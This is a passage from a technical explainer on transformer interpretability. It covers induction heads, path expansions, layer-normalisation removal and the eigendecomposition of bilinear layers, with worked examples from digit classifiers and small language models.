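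Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, which means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The QK circuit restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues detected copying automatically from the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copy. The measure is only a summary, since a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

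Elhage and colleagues compare this level of understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is fully known, but nobody can keep its billions of entries in mind. Single entries can also be misleading. A head may have a weight of zero for a useful pattern because another head already handles it.

### Two layers and 169 paths

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer read what heads in the first have written. Multiplying out the layers gives

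$$\ell_y = D(x_n,y) + \sum_{h}\sum_j A^h_{nj}V^h(x_j,y) + \sum_{g,h}\sum_j (A^hA^g)_{nj}\,V^{hg}(x_j,y)$$

The middle sum runs over all heads in both layers. The last sum runs over pairs, with $g$ in the first layer and $h$ in the second, and $V^{hg}$ is the table $W_U W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV} W_E$. With 12 heads per layer, the number of paths from token to logit is:

| Path | Number |
|---|---|
| Direct, through no head | 1 |
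| Through one head | 24 |
| Through one head in each layer | 144 |
| Total | 169 |

Each of the 144 pairs acts like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV table. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For instance, two previous-token heads in a row fetch information from two tokens back.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures which paths matter by running a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen. The first run saves the heads' outputs but keeps them out of the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. The second run inserts those saved outputs, which adds all paths through one head, and a third run adds the paths through pairs of heads. The change in loss at each step measures the contribution of the whole group of paths added. The 144 pairs, called virtual heads, together contributed little,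 and the individual heads in the second layer mattered most.

### Induction heads

The second-layer heads matter because some of them do something that no skip-trigram can. Suppose a text has mentioned the name *Dursley*, split into the tokens *D*, *urs* and *ley*, and the current token is again *D*. An induction head predicts *urs* as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of *urs* now also carries the information that *D* came before.
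2. In the second layer, the induction head at the current *D* looks for positions whose previous token was *D*, and so attends to *urs*.
3. Its OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of *urs*.

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens usually occur together, so it should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended to the expected positions.

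In the sum of 169 paths, however, an induction head appears as an ordinary single-head path from *urs* to the logit of *urs*. The previous-token head is missing from that path because it contributes to the attention pattern, which the sum takes as given. To find it, we have to expand the attention scores too. The query and the key of a second-layer head are each computed from 13 parts, the original embedding and the outputs of 12 earlier heads, so the scores of each such head expand into another 169 terms. The important term for induction combines the current token's embedding, on the query side, with the previous-token head's output, on the key side. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. Q-composition is the equivalent for queries, and V-composition produces the virtual heads.

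"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported that the only significant composition in its model was K-composition with one previous-token head. A later correction to the paper reports a bug in the code that produced its diagram of composition between heads. The corrected diagram still shows this connection, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

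Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in other two-layer attention-only models, in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Disabling a head increases the model's loss, and he measured how much of that increase he could reverse by replacing the head's attention scores with those of an idealised rule. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token reversed 99 percent. For the induction head, matching one token reversed about 65 percent. Also matching two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

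*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the induction heads task. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) states the bound for one layer as a requirement that the number of heads, multiplied by their dimension and the numerical precision, grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

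Induction heads also occur in unsimplified models, and Ferrando and colleagues report that they appear broadly in transformer language models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes them in six masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A hidden position has no token of its own to match, so the heads match its neighbours. The same first-layer head supplies both the query and the key, and the term for this pairing added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score. Every other term added less than 2.4.

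When a model has MLP layers, though, the circuit may include them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces an induction circuit in which the first attention layer gathers the current and previous states, which could have been enough. In the trained model, the first MLP layer processed this information before it reached the queries and keys of the second attention layer, so tables built only from attention matrices would not show that step.

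### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The sum of paths treats the attention patterns as fixed, but in normal use the softmax divides each weight by a total over all the tokens the head can attend to. Adding a word to the text can therefore reduce another word's effect without any direct connection between the two.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, then tried to use rules similar to skip-trigrams to predict when each feature would be active. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit got worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with cases where the feature was completely inactive.

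Some features also needed rules about which tokens must be absent. One feature responds to the end of a web address, after *://* and *com*. If *twitter* is in the text, it draws attention away from *://* and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues found rules like this for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. Each additional copy of a distracting word they put in front of a text lowered the activation further. They also found features that depend on how many times a word occurs. Looking up a single pair of tokens in the QK and OV tables would reveal neither effect, because both come from competition among all the tokens in the text.

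Even with the attention patterns frozen, a deep model's output is a sum over too many paths to read in practice. If each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through any one of them or skip the layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $13^L$ paths. GPT-2 Small has 12 such layers, which gives about 23 trillion paths before counting any that pass through its MLP layers. Most of these paths may be negligible, as the virtual heads were in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

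### Removing layer normalisation

Even with frozen attention patterns, layer normalisation keeps the sum from being exact. Most of the operation can be merged into neighbouring matrices, but not the division by the standard deviation. Paths that pass through different layers get different divisors, so their sizes are hard to compare.

Baroni and colleagues applied their remedy for GPT-2 Small, a fixed scaling followed by brief retraining, to all four sizes of GPT-2. Replacing every normalisation step at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one after another, over 300 to 800 training steps in total. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a single gradual switch to phase out all the normalisation steps together. The table gives the average loss per token on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The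 first column of losses is for models that had the same additional training but kept normalisation.

| Model | Parameters | Normalisation kept | Removed, Baroni and colleagues | Removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

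The largest increase, 0.067 for GPT-2 Small, corresponds to about 7 percent higher perplexity. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase of 0.009 for a model of similar scale that replaces softmax with a different function.

These averages don't show a serious failure in the XL model from Baroni and colleagues. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, its average loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The XL model from Kanavalau and colleagues avoided the problem, with an average loss of 2.65, compared with 2.47 when normalisation was kept. They explain that the last normalisation step, just before the unembedding, is the hardest to remove because without it a model can lower its training loss simply by making all its logits larger. To prevent this, they added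 a penalty that keeps the final vector near a fixed size.

Removing normalisation also changes somewhat how a model works inside. In GPT-2 Medium, the neurons that normally regulate how confident predictions are stopped having any effect. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using models without normalisation as stand-ins for the originals. They also tested attribution patching, a fast method that uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. Its accuracy did not improve, which suggests that its errors come from GPT-2's remaining nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the MLP layers. In an attention-only model, removing normalisation would make the sum of paths exact for any fixed set of attention patterns.

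### Attention heads that imitate an MLP layer

Leaving out the MLP layers doesn't guarantee a simpler model, because attention heads can do their computation. Huben and Morris (2023) proved this in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*. Their construction works when the MLP's activation function is SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, or a close approximation of ReLU or GeLU (GPT-2 uses GeLU).

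One head replaces one neuron. The head can attend to only two places, the current position and an extra "bias" token that contains no information. If the neuron's input is $x$, the head gives the current position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$. The softmax then assigns the current position a weight of

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \sigma(x)$$

The head's value is $x$ at the current position and zero at the bias token, so it outputs $x\,\sigma(x)$, exactly as the neuron would. The head needs only one dimension, whereas each head in GPT-2 has 64.

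Converting GPT-3's MLP layers would add 49,152 attention heads to the 96 already in each layer. There would then be about 4.8 million possible paths through one layer instead of 97. The added heads are also unusual because each can attend to only two places. Huben and Morris show that ordinary heads, which can attend to all earlier tokens, can approximate this restriction, but for GPT-2 this takes weights larger than a billion, which would interfere with common training methods.

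The tables for such a model would be as easy to compute as before, and its logits would still be a linear function of the tokens once the patterns were frozen. But the attention weight $\sigma(x)$ now determines how active the neuron is, so freezing the patterns would fix the state of every neuron. The sum of paths would then leave out the nonlinearity that makes MLP layers hard to interpret.

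## How can the weights of a bilinear layer be read directly?

Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposed bilinear layers as a tractable replacement for the MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues had left out. The note contains no experiments. Sharkey later worked with Pearce and colleagues on a method for reading a layer's table of coefficients, which they tested on image classifiers and small language models.

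### Why pairs of features are enough

Sharkey describes an MLP layer as a linear map whose results are then rescaled one by one:

$$\text{layer}(x) = m(x) \odot (Vx)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $m(x)$ contains the scaling factors. In a ReLU layer, each factor is 1 if the corresponding number in $Vx$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In general, we can find these factors only by running the layer on the input, so the formula doesn't help us explain what the layer does. In a bilinear layer, $m(x)$ is $Wx$, a second linear map.

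The difference matters when an input contains several features, meaning directions in the residual stream that stand for some property of the text, such as negation. If feature $d_1$ is present with strength $a_1$ and feature $d_2$ with strength $a_2$, a bilinear layer returns

$$a_1^2\,B(d_1,d_1) + 2a_1a_2\,B(d_1,d_2) + a_2^2\,B(d_2,d_2)$$

where each $B(d_i,d_j)$ is a vector that depends only on the weights. A third feature adds terms of its own and, unlike in a ReLU layer, leaves these three unchanged.

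Sharkey hoped this property would help with a larger problem, which is that a network may represent far more features than it has neurons, possibly too many to list. He speculated that a manageable set of pairwise rules might explain how a layer builds a huge number of features, just as a programmer can understand a program by reading its code without trying every input.

His note also adds bilinear layers to the sum of paths. In a one-layer transformer with fixed attention patterns, the input to the MLP layer is the current token's embedding plus what the heads have copied from earlier tokens. Multiplying out the layer's product gives a coefficient for each pair of tokens, including pairs of an earlier token with the current one. The layer can therefore avoid the *keep in bay* error of a single attention head by raising *mind* for the pair *keep* and *in*, and *bay* for *keep* and *at*.

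In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found such pairs in a one-layer model with 22 million parameters, which they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For one attention head, they listed the strongest interactions that predict a quotation mark. In 99 of the top 100, the earlier token was a verb like *say* or *whisper*, and the current token was a comma or a colon.

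### The interaction matrix

The layer that Pearce and colleagues analyze computes

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

and then multiplies the result by a third matrix, $P$, to bring it back to the size of the residual stream. Let $W_a$ and $V_a$ be row $a$ of each matrix, written as columns. A single number in $g(x)$ is then

$$g_a(x) = (W_a\cdot x)(V_a\cdot x) = x^\top (W_a V_a^\top)\,x$$

The matrix $W_aV_a^\top$ has an entry for every pair of input coordinates, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the coefficient of $x_ix_j$.

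Usually the interesting quantity is the layer's output along some direction $u$, such as the unembedding of *she*. Each $g_a$ contributes to that direction with a fixed weight $c_a = (P^\top u)_a$, so the matrices add up in the same proportions:

$$u\cdot P\,g(x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\,W_aV_a^\top$$

$Q$ is the interaction matrix for $u$. Stacking the interaction matrices for all the output coordinates gives the bilinear tensor, the three-way table of coefficients. In the 6-layer language model that Pearce and colleagues study, the residual stream has 512 dimensions, so each layer's tensor has about 134 million entries. The layer itself has 3.1 million parameters, and the interaction matrix for one direction has 262,144 entries.

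Almost half of those entries are redundant. The entries for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ multiply the same product, $x_ix_j$, so only their sum matters. For example, these two matrices both give $x_1x_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&5\\-4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Any square matrix $Q$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q+Q^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part, $A=\tfrac12(Q-Q^\top)$. The antisymmetric part adds nothing to the output $x^\top Q x$. Since $x^\top A x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^\top A^\top x$. Because $A^\top = -A$, this is $-x^\top A x$, so the number must be zero. Replacing $Q$ with its symmetric part therefore leaves every output unchanged.

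Symmetrising also removes arbitrary differences between models. Swapping $W$ and $V$, or doubling a row of $W$ while halving the same row of $V$, changes the weights but not the function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. The weights of a single neuron, by contrast, depend partly on chance during training.

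### Eigenvectors, and the case of $x_1x_2$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors $v_i$ at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. If each eigenvector has length one, then

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\,v_iv_i^\top \qquad\text{and so}\qquad x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

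In the 512-dimensional model, this turns a sum over 131,328 distinct pairs into an exactly equal sum of at most 512 squares. Each term depends only on how far the input extends along one direction. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, keeping only their terms gives the best possible approximation of $Q$ with that number of directions.

The simplest example is a layer that multiplies its two inputs, $g = x_1x_2$. Its weights are $W = (1, 0)$ and $V = (0, 1)$, and its symmetrised interaction matrix is

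$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $Q$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $+\tfrac12$. Multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $-\tfrac12$. Scaled to length one, the eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The two terms add back to the product:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} - \tfrac12\cdot\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2} = \frac{4x_1x_2}{4} = x_1x_2$$

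| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Positive term | Negative term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is present, and the positive term is larger when both inputs are present with the same sign. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that the layer responds to either input alone. One positive and one negative term always combine into a single multiplication, because $\lambda a^2 - \mu b^2 = (\sqrt\lambda\,a+\sqrt\mu\,b)(\sqrt\lambda\,a-\sqrt\mu\,b)$.

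Because of the squaring, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite, so its sign in a picture or a list is arbitrary. If an input partly matches the pattern and partly matches its opposite, the two matches cancel before the squaring.

### Adding biases

A bilinear layer of this kind gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, and it can't make an output simply proportional to one feature. Adding a constant to each linear map, called a bias, removes both restrictions. For example, $(x_1+2)(x_2+3)$ expands to

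$$x_1x_2 + 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 6$$

which has an interaction term, two linear terms and a constant. In an ordinary MLP layer a bias only shifts a neuron's input, but here it also creates direct linear effects.

The analysis stays the same if one appends a constant 1 to the input, so that $x_1$ alone becomes the pair $x_1\cdot 1$. The interaction matrix gains one row and one column, and in this example it is

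$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12&\tfrac32\\ \tfrac12&0&1\\ \tfrac32&1&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. They add that training often fails to use the flexibility biases offer.

### Choosing what to decompose

In a shallow model, the output directions come from the unembedding, and in a deeper model they come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the layer's output.

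If SAE features are also available for the layer's input, one can skip the eigenvectors and rewrite the tensor in terms of features. Each entry then shows how strongly a pair of input features drives one output feature. The SAEs for the 6-layer model have 2,048 features, which make about 2.1 million pairs. But only 30 features are active at each position, so at most 465 pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, can affect an output feature there.

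Without any features, one can use a higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had suggested in his note. The version that Pearce and colleagues use flattens the tensor into an ordinary matrix, with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each pair of inputs. A standard singular value decomposition then splits it into a sum:

$$B = \sum_i \sigma_i\; u^{(i)} \otimes q^{(i)}$$

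Each term combines an output direction $u^{(i)}$ with an interaction matrix $q^{(i)}$, and $\sigma_i$ gives its importance. The interaction matrices have eigenvectors as before.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier for handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. The second most important direction depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and overall the results were no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

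### Reading digits from the weights

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. The classifier consists of an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output matrix with a direction for each digit. Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for each direction and used the embedding weights to turn them into images, which requires no data.

For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The largest is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the lower part. Those with negative eigenvalues match features that count against a 5, such as a curve in the top right. In a classifier for pictures of clothes, the top eigenvectors pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

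In a similar classifier with 300 dimensions, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only the top 10 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1 percent of accuracy. They also found that a single eigenvector can be misleading. The three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to a horizontal line across the middle, so it probably cancels the response to 4s.

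The decomposition can also explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The classifier still labeled it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than the other digits. The classifier also mislabeled a 2 as a 7 because the image had a straight top stroke and a steep diagonal, which matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than they matched the curved strokes in the eigenvectors for 2.

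Readable pictures would mean little if they changed with each training run, so Pearce and colleagues trained models of the same size several times and compared their eigenvectors. The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity is lower between models of different sizes. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 between the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional model and their closest matches in a 300-dimensional one, though vectors that similar can still look alike as images.

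Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, obtained similar pictures after putting an activation function back into the layer to improve performance. They chose a function that keeps the layer close to bilinear, and the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. However, with this function the sum of squares no longer exactly equals the layer's output.

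Overfitting is also visible in the eigenvectors. Without countermeasures, they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues removed these patches by adding random noise to the training images. Rotating or blurring the images did not remove them, and neither did dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training. Accuracy rose from 97.6 percent without noise to 98.1 percent with a moderate amount, then fell to 97.2 percent with the strongest noise, which had about three times the magnitude of a typical digit. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the most readable model was not the most accurate. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that make the classifier misread an image.

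### Recovering a hidden rule

The digit pictures look plausible, but nobody knows what the correct explanation of a digit classifier would be. Pearce and colleagues therefore used a puzzle with a known answer, which Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers in 2023. The task is to find the rule behind a network's labeling of MNIST images as true or false. An image counts as true if it resembles one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with black and white reversed.

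Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the puzzle for the original network, using several methods, the training data and a hint. That network isn't bilinear, so eigendecomposition doesn't work on it. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its outputs for true and false. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and the others were between −0.04 and 0.02. The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue showed the target picture, and a learned bias set the threshold for deciding when an image was similar enough.

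The result confirms that the method can recover a real computation from weights alone. But the rule suits the method unusually well, because a squared match responds to a pattern and its opposite, which is almost exactly what the puzzle requires. MNIST is also an easy dataset that even linear models can solve, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) note in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.

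### A circuit for "not"

Language is a harder test, and the literature is still small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) counts only a handful of interpretability works that analyze this kind of structure directly.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg studied what makes their one-layer TinyStories model predict *swim*. When they decomposed the output direction for *swim*, the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that would suit any verb. They therefore subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as *run* and *eat*. One positive eigenvector then responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector was less clear, because it responded to phrases like *love to* and also to putting on clothes, probably because *swim* also begins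 *swimsuit*.

A strong negative eigenvector lowered the score of *swim* when the text already contained words related to swimming. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that this eigenvector corrects for the attention layer, which promotes *swim* after any such word, so that the MLP layer can make more specific predictions. They saw the same pattern for other words but did not test this explanation.

The best-known example comes from the fourth layer of the later 6-layer model, which has about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues found two SAE features there that are active on words like *not* and *never*. The feature they call "not-good" promotes positive words such as *good* and *nice*, while "not-bad" promotes negative words such as *bad* and *hurt*. Their output directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

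To see what produces the not-good feature, they rewrote its interaction matrix in terms of input features. The strongest interactions were between features for negation and features that promote negative words. Neither group had much effect without the other. If a story has turned sad and *bad* is a likely next word, then *not* reverses the expectation and makes *good* more likely. (The paper describes the same group of input features as negative in one paragraph and positive in the next, but only the first reading makes the circuit a negation.)

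As with $x_1x_2$, two eigenvalues stand out, one positive (0.62) and one negative (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the input shifts towards the positive eigenvector and the not-good feature becomes active. Together, the two terms act as a single product of, roughly, "negative sentiment" and "negation".

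Pearce and colleagues used only these two eigenvectors to predict the activation of the not-good feature. The correlation with its actual activation was 0.66, or 0.76 when they counted only the inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44 percent of the variation, so the other eigenvectors still matter a good deal. They also say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a bilinear layer can contain a readable circuit but does not show how many others are equally clear.

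### Approximating SAE features with one or two eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test on many features in three models: the 6-layer TinyStories model and two models trained on web pages, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For each SAE feature at about two thirds of the model's depth, they computed the interaction matrix, kept only the top eigenvectors and compared the resulting prediction with the feature's real activation.

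The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the correlations with two eigenvectors ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. If this held generally, people could understand most features from one or two directions instead of hundreds.

These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues report lower correlations when a feature is inactive, which they attribute to noise. A few eigenvectors can thus predict the strength of an active feature, but are worse at predicting the small variations in its input when it is off.

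The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
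| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction error measures how much the SAE's reconstruction differs from the layer's output, and loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces that output. Both improve by only about 10 percent from the first row to the last, while the mean correlation more than triples. In the SAEs with less training, the features fell into two groups, those that two eigenvectors approximated well and those they approximated badly. With more training, more features fell into the first group.

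The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, so the change must come from the SAEs. A low correlation might therefore mean that a feature depends on many directions, or that the SAE has not finished training. The usual quality measures would barely differ between these cases. The correlation was still rising in the last row, so 0.59 may not be its final value.

### When an eigenvector is not a feature

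Even with a perfect output direction, the eigenvectors need not match the features that the model uses, because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are at right angles and features don't have to be. Suppose a layer's output is $(a\cdot x)^2 + (b\cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are two meaningful directions of length one, 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors lie along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The eigendecomposition still gives the output exactly, but neither eigenvector is one of the two features. If $a$ and $b$ were at right angles, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would be equally valid eigenvectors.

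Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem mainly when an output depends on many directions. A single eigenvector can also mix several meanings. In the digit classifier, the positive part of one eigenvector for the digit 1 represents 1s that lean one way, and the negative part represents 1s that lean the other way. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect more mixing in language models, where any one text contains only a small fraction of the possible words. They compare this to a version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the image. Patterns in different quarters would never occur together, so one eigenvector could combine four unrelated patterns with little interference.

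One possible solution, which Pearce and colleagues suggest as future work, is to decompose the tensor into directions that needn't be perpendicular. Another is to interpret several directions as a group. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders for finding quadratic features in a language model's activations. The individual directions they found were inconsistent, but the space they spanned together was stable. The same may be true of eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues, such as those for the top stroke of a 5.

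In a network with several bilinear layers, the input to the second layer already contains products of the original inputs, so that layer's eigenvectors no longer correspond directly to images or words. Dooms and colleagues found that they could not simply reuse the single-layer method there.

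## Can a whole bilinear network be analysed, and not just one layer?

A second bilinear layer multiplies numbers that are already products. If the first layer computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, the second can multiply them to get $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and a third can combine two such terms into a product of eight inputs. Each layer doubles the polynomial's degree, the highest number of factors in any term, so $L$ layers give a degree of $2^L$. One layer's interaction matrix has an entry for every pair of inputs, but the equivalent table for two layers needs an entry for every group of four.

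These are the sizes for a stack of layers as wide as those in the 6-layer model from Pearce and colleagues, leaving out attention:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Stored weights | Coefficients for one output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 million | 262,144 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 million | 69 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 9.4 million | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 6 | 64 | 19 million | about $10^{173}$ |

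Many of the coefficients are duplicates, because the order of the factors doesn't matter, but two layers still have about 2.9 billion distinct ones.

Nobody can write out the larger tables, but they are well defined, and their entries are the same for every text. An ordinary transformer has no such table. Tarasov and colleagues point out that the three matrices of a SwiGLU layer can be stacked into a three-way array, but that the layer's computation doesn't use the array as a whole. *TensorLens* (2026) expresses an entire ordinary transformer as a tensor, but the tensor's entries change with the input text.

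### Attention without a softmax

A softmax is not a polynomial, so attention has to change too. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaces it with the product of two attention scores. Each head has two sets of query and key matrices and computes

$$A_{nj} = \bigl(r_n^\top W_{QK}^{(1)}\, r_j\bigr)\bigl(r_n^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\, r_j\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{output}_n = \sum_{j\le n} A_{nj}\,W_{OV}\,r_j$$

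where $r_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, as before. Each score contains two running vectors, and the output multiplies in a fifth, so this bilinear attention has degree 5. Two such layers reach degree 25. In a fully bilinear transformer, where a bilinear layer follows each attention layer, every block multiplies the degree by 10, and twelve blocks reach a degree of one trillion.

The change removes the normalisation across tokens that makes softmax attention hard to interpret. $A_{nj}$ depends only on the vectors at positions $n$ and $j$, so in the first layer an extra word doesn't change the weight on any other word. However, the weights no longer sum to one, and they can be negative.

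Bilinear attention is also less expressive. The attention pattern for a whole text is a matrix, and under softmax its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) can be as high as the number of tokens. Before later tokens are masked, the rank of a bilinear pattern is at most the square of the head's dimension. For a 64-dimensional head this limit is 4,096, so it matters only for texts with more tokens than that.

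### What fits into the polynomial and what doesn't

The residual stream is easy to include in the analysis. Adding a layer's input to its output adds a polynomial of lower degree, which the layer's own table can absorb if the input includes the constant 1 used for biases. Without that constant or a residual stream, a stack of $L$ bilinear layers can produce only terms with exactly $2^L$ factors, but real problems often depend on terms with fewer.

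Normalisation is harder to handle. RMSNorm, a common simplification of layer normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. In a bilinear layer without biases, dividing the input by $s$ divides every output by $s^2$, so the interactions keep their relative sizes. But the model then adds this output to a vector in the residual stream that has a different divisor, and the relative sizes of the two depend on the text. Riggs says that RMSNorm can be treated as part of the tensor, but does not give the construction.

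Other researchers avoid the problem. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over many inputs. This average is fixed after training, so it can be merged into a neighbouring matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise their language model only once, just before the unembedding, with a single number computed from the first token's vector. This changes the size of the logits but not their order. The models Riggs trained also normalise queries and keys, which breaks the tensor form, so a small part of each model falls outside the analysis.

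Mixture-of-experts layers can't be written as a single polynomial either. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selection switches abruptly as the input changes, and a polynomial can't represent such a switch. One can still write a separate polynomial for each combination of experts, but choosing two of eight experts allows 28 combinations in one layer and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ over twelve layers.

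### Working with a table too large to write down

Storing only the small tensor of each layer, without multiplying them out into one large tensor, avoids the size problem. A large tensor stored as small connected ones is called a tensor network. Many useful quantities can be computed from the small tensors alone. The most important is the inner product of two networks, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in their full tensors.

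Suppose two networks have layers of the form $P\bigl((Wx)\odot(Vx)\bigr)$, and primes mark the second network's weights. The calculation starts with the identity matrix, $G_0 = I$, and then does the following for each layer:

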